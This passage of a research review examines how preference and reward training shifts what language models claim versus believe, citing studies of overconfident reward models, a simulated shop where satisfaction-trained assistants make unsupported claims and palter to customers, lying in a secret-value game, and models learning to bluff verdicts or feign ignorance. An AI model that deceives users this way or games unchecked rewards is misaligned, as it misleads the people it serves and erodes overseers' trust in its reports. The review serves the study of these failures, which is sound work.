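Results depended heavily on the starting policy. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to outputs becoming less varied after prolonged training. Starting from a point between earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

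### Why restarting helps

The KL penalty gives another reason to restart. Let p_0 be the original policy, R_k the reward model in round k and β the strength of the penalty. If every round reaches its optimum and continues from the last policy, the result after k rounds is

p_k(x) ∝ p_0(x) e^{(R_1(x) + … + R_k(x))/β}

If every round restarts from the original policy, it is

p_k(x) ∝ p_0(x) e^{R_k(x)/β}

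In the first case, the errors of every past reward model stay in the sum, whereas in the second, an error disappears once the latest reward model no longer contains it.

Suppose the original policy uses "certain" in 20% of its answers, and an error in the first reward model doubles the odds of the word, raising its share to 33%. If later reward models neither reward nor penalize the word, a policy that restarts from the original each round goes back to 20%, while one that continues from the previous round stays at 33%. If instead every reward model doubles the odds because raters like the word, the share after four rounds is 33% with restarts and 80% without. Restarting therefore limits an artifact that comes from the raters but can't remove it.

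Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found the same contrast with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained it to prefer the latest model's answers to the initial model's. When each round continued from the last model, the trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly persisted or faded. It grew only when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second round.

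These were mostly traits of personality and tone, so the result is evidence about how artifacts accumulate rather than about factual beliefs. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues is similarly limited because its gold reward model is correct by definition. The experiment shows that new comparisons can repair a reward model's errors, but not what happens when the raters are biased.

### How confident wording earns reward

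Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence regardless of the answer. They added confidence scores to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence score, one with 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. The models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one.

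Standard preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn this preference from ratings of such scores. They may have generalized from raters' liking for an assertive tone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a related bias in newer reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

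To see whether the bias reaches the policy, Leng and colleagues trained models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In one version, a quarter of the single-exchange prompts asked the model to state its confidence. These are the results for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without reasoning first:

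| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 93% |
| PPO without confidence requests | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 100% |
| PPO with confidence requests and a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 89% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on that average otherwise. Ordinary PPO lowered ECE here, but only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Across the study, ordinary PPO raised ECE in some tests and lowered it in others.

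The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the reward model. The policy trained with the uncorrected reward model came to state almost complete confidence in everything, and its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues trained the corrected reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The reward model's bias therefore caused much of the overconfidence in this setting. The effect on a Mistral model was smaller.

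All of this concerns stated belief, and a model's wording can differ from its internal belief. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) found that when GPT-4o explained its verdicts on political claims, the assertiveness of its explanations was only weakly related to a separate measure of its certainty. The study did not compare models before and after reward training, so it can't show whether the reward caused the mismatch.

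Studies of a single round of preference training also point toward overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO left a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worse calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to check its own work flagged 68% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards.

No published study appears to have tracked calibration through repeated rounds of preference training, so whether the damage grows over several rounds is untested. *EpiCaR* (2026) comes close. It trained models on their own solutions to math problems for three rounds, after which calibration typically stabilized, but its baseline loop selected solutions with an answer key, which does not reward sounding sure. If raters' preference for confident answers stays the same, the formulas above predict that overconfidence will accumulate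 when each round continues from the last policy, and stay roughly constant when each round restarts from the original one.

### When the model supplies the judgments

Self-rewarding training does not use human raters. In the usual version, described in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model writes several answers to a prompt and then scores them when prompted to act as a judge. DPO trains the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers, and the new model repeats the process. Because the same model writes and scores the answers, each round changes both the policy and the judge.

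Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tested two rounds on Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size judged poorly when prompted, so the reward was instead how much more likely an answer had become since the start of training. For comparison, they used an external reward model supplemented with correct answers from the tasks. The table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests:

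| Model and source of reward | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, its own judgments | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, external | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3, its own judgments | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, external | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to bias that accumulates when the model must pick a winner between equally good answers, but much of it may be noise. When they compared how successive Llama 3 models ranked the same answers, the rank correlation was −0.22 after the first round and −0.08 after the second, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. A stable bias would have produced similar rankings. Giving less weight to judgments on which successive models disagreed raised Llama 3's final accuracy to 83.4% and Llama 2's to 50.5%.

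A model that judges itself can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) had one model follow instructions and check its own answers against a list of requirements. By step 400, its score on IFEval, a program-graded test of instruction following, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1% while its reward rose. The judge had drifted toward answering "yes" to every requirement. Training the judge on labeled examples and penalizing uniform approval reduced the problem.

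### What the convergence proof guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, gave a proof that self-rewarding training converges. Their model has no separate judging step. The reward for an answer y is log p_t(y), the log-probability that the current model gives it. With a KL penalty of strength β, the exact solution for one round is

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) e^{log p_t(y)/β} = p_t(y)^{1 + 1/β}

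With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5. If a model starts with a 60% probability on 1791 and 40% on 1792, the probability on 1791 would rise to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The theorem assumes a much weaker penalty, which makes the sharpening faster.

The proof follows a quantity called the policy condition number:

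κ_t = E[1 / p_t(y*_t)]

Here y*_t is the model's own most likely answer, and the average E runs over prompts. If the model gives its top answer 60% on every prompt, κ is 1.67. If it is certain every time, κ is 1. Fu and colleagues proved that

κ_T ≤ U + q^T (κ_0 − U)

where q is less than 1, so the influence of the initial κ_0 shrinks by a constant factor each round. The fixed point U is the limit of this bound. If U were 1.25, for instance, the model's typical probability for its own top answer (the harmonic mean over prompts) would eventually be at least 80%.

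Their main theorem limits how often the model remains unsure. After T rounds with n training pairs each, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

P(p_T(y*_T) ≤ 1 − δ) ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) × (1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^{(T−1)/2})

The left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. On the right side, c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two answers. More data per round lowers the whole bound, but more rounds shrink only the term with κ_0.

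Fu and colleagues' conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor start is weaker than it sounds because of how they define their terms. Since c covers the initial model too, κ_0 cannot exceed 1/c. The second term in the parentheses is therefore never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The theorem also takes c and γ as given, although they depend on how the later models turn out.

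For belief drift, the more important limitation is that the theorem doesn't consider whether the model's answers are true. A model that goes from 60% to 100% confidence that the composer died in 1791 satisfies the guarantee even if the correct year is 1792. The exact update never changes which answer is most likely, so the initial model's mistakes remain as its uncertainty disappears. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model internally consistent rather than fitting it to an external preference. Their fixed point therefore bounds the model's confidence, much like the endpoint of majority-vote training.

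### Whether models favor their own answers

Self-rewarding training would be riskier if models preferred their own answers simply because they had written them. Earlier studies reported such a preference, but many of the judges were comparing answers to questions they could not solve. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often a judge chose its own answer when it was worse than the alternative. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, measured how often the judge chose that, and counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

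In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. A real preference remained in other cases. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the excess preference was 12 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, 5 points for the 7-billion-parameter version, and zero for three smaller models.

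Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had produced each item. Labeling an item as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it. This matches the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

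In a self-rewarding loop, however, every candidate usually comes from the same model. A bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels when the judge compares two, so it can't affect which wins. It does matter when the judge accepts or rejects answers one at a time, as in the checklist experiment, or when some candidates come from other models. A preference for answers to which the model already assigns high probability would not cancel, and the reward in the convergence proof includes this preference.

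## Training for user satisfaction

Most RLHF experiments measure a model's statements. In a simulated online shop, researchers can compare the evidence given to the model, the claim it makes to a customer, and the probability it assigns to that claim when asked separately.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the shop and trained its assistants for *RLHS*. Each scenario offers three products of the same kind, such as televisions. The assistant sees eight features for each product, some marked "not specified". The customer sees only the prices and asks about one feature they need, such as 8K resolution.

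A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer. It picked the better of two versions of the service before learning whether the product had the feature. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), with PPO in some runs and DPO in others.

They also scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. After PPO, Llama 2 reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases had an average value of −0.71. When the simulated customer learned the outcome before choosing the better service, satisfaction ended at 0.41 and value at 0.18. The two training runs differed in what the simulated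 customer knew, so the harm came from rewarding immediate satisfaction rather than from fine-tuning itself.

People reacted much as the simulated customers did. In a study with 200 participants, those who used the Llama 3 assistant trained on immediate satisfaction rated it 3.74 out of 5 after the conversation and 2.65 after learning whether the product met their needs. Those who used the assistant trained with knowledge of outcomes rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterward.

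### What the assistants claimed

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistants trained on immediate satisfaction in 1,200 scenarios, each with three versions. The versions differed only in whether the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it or came with no information about it. The cheapest product would be the best buy if it had the feature, so training for customer satisfaction gives an assistant the most incentive to exaggerate about that product. A second language model classified the claims in the replies.

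These are the results for Llama 3, before and after RLHF:

| Feature in the product data | Claimed present | Claimed unknown | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

In one conversation, a customer needed a microwave oven with a quick-start button. The product data listed the button for two ovens but had no information about it for the third, which was the cheapest. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two ovens and mentioned that it was unclear whether the third had the button. After RLHF, it told the customer that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

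The odds of an unsupported positive claim rose about 21-fold when the feature was unknown and 16-fold when it was absent, a statistically significant difference. Llama 2's rate of such claims rose similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% for unknown features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones.

To summarize the table in one number, Liang and colleagues used Cramér's V, which is 0 if the claims are unrelated to the product data and 1 if the data fully determine them. For a table with three rows and three columns,

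V = √(χ² / 2N)

where N is the number of replies and χ² measures how far the table is from one in which every row has the same mix of claims. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 for Llama 3. The same calculation on the percentages for Llama 2 gives a fall from 0.43 to 0.21.

Some of the new replies misled customers without making a false claim. A customer who needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter was told that the cheapest model "may meet your requirement", but not that the filter type was missing from the data. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, and it became more harmful after RLHF. A reply with paltering lowered the value of the customer's purchase by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after, compared with a similar reply without it.

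### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Liang and colleagues turned this into a measurement, the Bullshit Index, which compares a model's claims with its internal belief:

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average internal belief in statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is an ordinary correlation between its beliefs and its yes-or-no claims.

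Suppose five of ten products have a feature, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of those five having it and 0.1 to each of the others. In its replies to customers, it lists eight products as having the feature, including three that don't. Its average belief is 0.6 for the eight and 0.1 for the other two, σ is 0.4, and √(0.8 × 0.2) is also 0.4. So r and the index are both 0.5.

| Belief for products with the feature | Belief for products without it | Products claimed to have it | r | Index |
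|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | The five that do | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | The five that do and three others | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 55% | The five that do and three others | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | Only the five that don't | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows a systematic liar, which has the same index as the honest model in the first row, so Liang and colleagues also check the sign of r.

In the shop setting, they measured the model's belief by asking it whether a product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and recording the probability of the first token of its answer. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

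High scores on other tests are harder to interpret. On a set of scenarios with unwelcome facts, such as an investment fund's high risk, GPT-4o mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987 without extra training. But the correct answer was always to disclose the fact. If a model's beliefs hardly vary, they can't correlate strongly with its claims, however honest it is. The correlations printed beside these scores are also ten times the values the formula implies, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

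### Whether belief moved too

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. In the terms used here, the model's stated belief changed while its internal belief largely stayed the same.

Part of this is well supported. The index rose, whereas it would have fallen if the model had come to believe whatever it told customers, because its beliefs and claims would have matched more closely. Positive claims also increased most where the model gave a low probability that the product had the feature. The claims still carried some information about whether a feature was present. After RLHF, Llama 3 told customers that a feature was absent in 25.8% of cases where it was absent, compared with 1.2% where it was present.

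However, the index cannot show that internal belief stayed the same. In the third row of the example, the model's belief in absent features has risen from 10% to 55%, yet the index is the same as in the second row, because a correlation doesn't change when all beliefs are shifted or rescaled in the same way. The index would also rise if training made the beliefs noisier. A direct test would compare the average belief before and after RLHF for present, unknown and absent features. Liang and colleagues report how claims relate to the product data and to beliefs, but not how beliefs relate to the product data.

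The evidence is weakest for unknown features, although they produced the largest rise in positive claims. The question about claims had an "unspecified" option, but the question about belief allowed only "yes" or "no". The model had no way to indicate that the information was missing, so its probability for "yes" may reflect a guess about what ovens usually have, or a preference for one of the options.

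Another limit is that the prompt contains the answer. When the product data list a feature as absent, the belief question mostly tests whether the model can still read the list. It can't show what would happen to a belief the model has to recall from training, such as the year a composer died. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that answer probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

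There is slight evidence that RLHF on shop conversations also harmed Llama 3's performance on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, its accuracy on question answering fell from 57%, only a little above chance, to 50%, the level of guessing. On a second benchmark, TrustLLM, the average score on hallucination tasks barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43.

The evidence therefore favors "uncommitted" over "confused" for features that the data list as absent. For unknown features, the experiment can't separate the two.

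### The truth direction after ordinary post-training

Activations offer a way to look at belief without asking the model a question. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions, using Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They gave each model simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India", and calculated

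t = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

The result, t, is the model's truth direction. A probe scores a new statement by how far the statement's activation lies along t.

The directions in the base and post-trained models were very similar. Du and colleagues fitted probes on five of six sets of statements and tested them on the remaining set, holding out each set in turn. On the activations of the fully post-trained Llama, the base model's probe was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the post-trained model's own probe. The results for Mistral were similar, although Du and colleagues excluded an intermediate version because its probes did no better than chance.

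The base model's direction could also change the post-trained Llama's answers. Adding or subtracting t from a model's activations can switch its verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 in the post-trained Llama, and the post-trained model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88.

The method can detect changes, such as the one post-training made to the direction associated with refusing requests. Adding the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

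Because the truth direction is stable, a probe fitted before ordinary post-training can often still be used afterwards, but individual claims may move along that direction. Training could move "this oven has a quick-start button" from the false end to the true end without changing the direction. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, a probe fitted before training still ranked true cases above false ones after a model learned to bluff, but most of the false cases had moved past the probe's cutoff. Du and colleagues also used plain facts that the model had no reason to deny after training, whereas the shop rewarded particular false claims.

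Training that changes what a model asserts can shift its truth scores by very different amounts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured these scores in Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model to play historical figures raised the score of false beliefs from the figure's own time by only 0.05, although the model adopted the role almost every time. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the score of false statements about historical evils by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction considerably, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original.

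Detecting lies that please the user may require a separate probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, including plain facts, detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.74 in base Llama models, but only 0.62 in the post-trained 70-billion-parameter version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the instructions in a prompt can also change the direction a probe finds.

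The closest activation-based counterpart to the shop is a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and the reward favors telling an ally the true value and a rival the false one. After training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model lied to the rival every time. A probe fitted on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, as if the model's beliefs had been reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

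The first probe failed because the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same with an ally, so it could have learned to detect either. The second shows that the true value could still be recovered from a model rewarded for false answers, which supports the "uncommitted" interpretation of the shop. But the prompt again contains the true value, so the probe may have found a copy of the input rather than a belief.

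### What a second round would learn from

Liang and colleagues trained their assistants for one round and did not train a successor on the resulting conversations, but their figures show what such data would contain. With equal numbers of present, unknown and absent features, 73% of Llama 3's positive claims before RLHF were about features listed as present. After RLHF, 39% were, slightly more than the 33% that would result from claiming every feature.

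The effect on a successor would probably depend on whether the developer kept the product data in the training examples. If the data were included, the successor could learn to contradict evidence it can still read. If the examples contained only the visible conversation, its only evidence would be the claims, which describe 83% of the products as having the feature. A successor that treated those claims as reports would acquire false beliefs, even though the earlier model may never have held them.

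## Rewarding a verdict that no one checks

The customers in the simulated shop could not check what the assistants told them. A program that gives verifiable rewards can have a similar limitation, because it can often check one answer to a question but not the opposite one. For example, tests can prove that a piece of code is wrong, but passing them all doesn't prove that it is right. A program that rewards the verdict "correct" whenever the tests find no fault therefore also rewards it when the tests miss a bug.

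In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. In their code task, a model that calls a program correct always gets a reward of b. A model that calls it buggy also has to give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. It gets r if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. When the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff, and answering "buggy" with a counterexample is an attempt.

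### Three tasks

For the code task, Bottman and Oblomkov took short Python functions and made buggy copies by changing one spot in each. One function computes the nth term of an arithmetic progression, and its buggy copy uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, the original returns 9 and the copy returns 7, so these inputs are a valid counterexample. Half of the programs were correct. The models were a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model and Phi-3.5-mini, both already fine-tuned on examples of the task.

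In the logic task, the model is given facts, rules and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows. If p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2, and p4 follows from p3, then p4 is derivable. Changing the last rule so that p4 needs p6 makes it underivable. The model must support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both exactly, but the reward deliberately gave b = 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this verdict had the same role as "correct" in the code task. A valid proof earned 1, a valid list earned r and an invalid list earned nothing. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on problems with proofs two or three levels deep.

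The abstention task uses grade-school math problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so this is the same game with b = λ for "I don't know" and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. The unchecked verdict here is a claim of ignorance, which is false if the model could have solved the problem.

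### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

Let p be the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepts before training. On a buggy program, a bluff earns b and an attempt earns pr on average. In a GRPO group of n answers with k attempts and n − k bluffs, subtracting the group's average reward gives these expected advantages:

A_attempt = ((n − k)/n) × (pr − b)

A_bluff = (k/n) × (b − pr)

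Training favors attempts if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1, whatever the mix of answers. In the abstention task, the threshold is λ = p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 for a model that gets 70% of its answers right.

A model that always bluffs is at a fixed point, since groups with equal rewards give no training signal. Raising r afterwards would not change the model, because it no longer makes any attempts that could earn r.

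To test the threshold, Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty, the share of buggy programs or underivable goals on which the model gave the honest verdict. In the abstention task, honesty was the share of problems the model answered. They counted a run as surviving if honesty was at least 60% at the last evaluation, and as collapsed if it was at most 20%. The last two columns of the table show the closest ratios on either side of the change from one outcome to the other, with every run surviving at one ratio and every run collapsing at the other.

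| Task and starting model | p | All runs collapsed at pr/b = | All runs survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, after practice | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5 | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
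| Abstention | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

"Practice" means earlier reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. No run above a ratio of 1 collapsed, although the threshold has no fitted constants. But most entries come from a single run, and the code results leave a wide gap.

In the abstention runs at a ratio of 0.78, the model learned to say "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems. These included every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training, so a reward meant to discourage guessing produced false claims of ignorance. "Rewarding calibrated confidence" covers rewards that score a stated confidence, which avoid the all-or-nothing choice between answering and abstaining.

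Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but the experiments did not. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would lower the threshold for the two-level model to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

#### The same payment with two outcomes

On the three-level logic problems, the model's skill determined whether a bluff or an attempt brought more reward on average. With r/b = 1.39, the original model had a ratio of 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92, so a bluff brought slightly more. After practice raised p to 0.77, the ratio was 0.77 × 1.39 = 1.07, and an attempt brought more.

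The two models began almost equally honest, at 94% and 97%. Across three runs of each model, the original fell to between 4% and 15% within 40 steps and ended at 20% to 47% after 160 steps. The practiced model never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%.

Even with practice, the model could still become dishonest. In one run with a lower reward, which put the practiced model's ratio at 0.93, honesty fell below 20% and was only 38% after 100 steps. The higher success rate may also not explain the whole difference at r/b = 1.39, because practice had already taught the model to answer "derivable" reliably where that was right, which matters because of an effect that the simple threshold leaves out.

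### The pull from cases where the verdict is right

A model that says "correct" about a buggy program is bluffing, but the same verdict is right for a correct program. Training on correct programs makes the model more likely to say "correct" about them and, because the parameters are shared, about buggy programs too.

Let h be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. The program's group pushes the log-odds of that verdict in proportion to h(1 − h) times the difference in average reward between "buggy" and "correct". That difference is pr − b on a buggy program and −c on a correct one, where c is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one. Let W_t be the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and W_o the sum over the correct ones. The combined push on buggy programs is then positive if

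W_t (p̃r − b) − s W_o c > 0

Here p̃ is the success rate averaged with the weights h(1 − h), so programs on which the model always gives the same verdict don't count. The coupling s compares the effect of a correct program's update on buggy programs with the effect of another buggy program's update. Dividing by W_t b gives

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s W_o c / (W_t b)

Before training, the Qwen coding model had a W_o/W_t of 1.04, an s of 0.89 and c equal to b, so κ was about 0.92. Honesty on buggy programs should therefore rise from the first step only if pr/b, calculated with the unweighted p, is above about 2.1.

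But κ goes to zero as the model becomes consistent on correct programs, because h(1 − h) goes to zero on those programs and so does W_o. Runs with a ratio between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore move toward bluffing at first and then recover, if some attempts remain.

At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coding model's honesty fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100. On two-level logic problems at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered. A developer who stopped the coding run at step 40 would have concluded that the reward taught the model to bluff.

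Training the Qwen coding model only on buggy programs sets κ to zero. In a single run at the same ratio of 1.25, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But with no correct programs in training, nothing kept its verdict on them from changing, and by step 30 it called all of them buggy.

### A real checker and a random reward

The threshold uses the success rate before training, but that rate can rise during training if the reward depends on whether attempts are valid. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The average reward was the same at first, but the model could not increase it by writing better lists.

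On two-level problems at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in the four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. All four lottery runs ended at 0% or 1%. At this ratio, an attempt earns as much reward as a bluff once 81% of attempts succeed. The checker raised the model's success rate from 77% to about 86%, passing 81% while the model was still attempting some problems.

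Below the threshold, training makes attempts rarer, while the checker makes the remaining ones better. This is the race in the paper's title. Honesty recovers if the success rate passes b/r before the attempts run out; otherwise the collapse is permanent. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker recovered within 100 steps. On three-level problems at 0.92, the checker left the model at 20% to 47%, compared with 0.2% or less in the three lottery runs.

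Success rates could also rise because a model attempts only the problems it finds easy. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by looking up how often the original model had succeeded on the same problems. Late in the 0.95 runs, the share of valid attempts was 12 percentage points higher than the original model's, and easier problems explained only about one of those points.

A random reward doesn't always cause collapse. In the lottery runs on two-level problems, honesty ended at 87% at a ratio of 1.07 and stayed near 100% at a ratio of 3. The lottery fails just below the threshold because the success rate cannot catch up.

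Two developers can therefore use the same final reward and get different models. When the two-level model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then switched to the reward that had put the ratio at 0.95, it stayed between 89% and 99% honest. Bluffs reappeared after the switch, but by then attempts succeeded often enough to earn more reward than bluffs.

### Paying too much for the honest verdict

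By the simple threshold, a higher payment for a valid counterexample can only help. But the influence between the two kinds of program runs both ways, so making "buggy" more attractive on buggy programs also makes the model more likely to say it about correct ones. If s′ measures the influence in this direction, correct programs start to lose out when

p̃r/b > 1 + W_o c / (s′ W_t b)

For both code models, this ceiling is at a pr/b of about 2.2, barely above the point where honesty on buggy programs rises from the start. One run per model on each side of the ceiling gave these results after 100 steps:

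| Model and ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5, pr/b = 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5, pr/b = 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5, before training | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| Phi-3.5, pr/b = 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5, pr/b = 3 | 87% | 52% | 70% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found more bugs but also reported bugs in about half of the correct programs. Overall, Qwen's verdicts became less accurate than before training, and Phi's became no more accurate. False accusations received no reward. The models learned to answer "buggy" on programs where it was right and generalized this to correct programs, just as bluffing generalized from programs where "correct" was right. The effect was slight on the logic problems, where the two-level model's estimated ceiling is near 4, above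 every ratio tested.

### What a probe found after the collapse

A model that calls every goal derivable has changed its stated belief completely. To see what happened inside the model, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and was 99% accurate. They then applied the same probe and cutoff to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

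The probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But with its cutoff at zero, it now classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable goals as derivable.

| Models trained from the two-level model | Average score, underivable goals | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Honest at the end of training | −18 to −9 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Collapsed | +2 to +13 | 0.92 to 0.99 |

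In the collapsed models, derivable goals averaged +22 to +27, so false cases had moved most of the way across the scale but remained below the true ones. A new probe fitted to each collapsed model's activations was at least 97% accurate, which confirms that the activations still distinguished true cases from false ones. The original probe was only 90% accurate on three-level problems, and its AUROC on them after collapse was 0.90 to 0.95.

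This is stronger evidence of retained knowledge than the shop experiment or the secret-value game could give, because the model has to work out whether the goal follows, whereas the prompts in those two stated the answer. Each underivable problem was also a copy of a derivable one with a single change to one rule, so the probe could not rely on prompt length or the number of rules.

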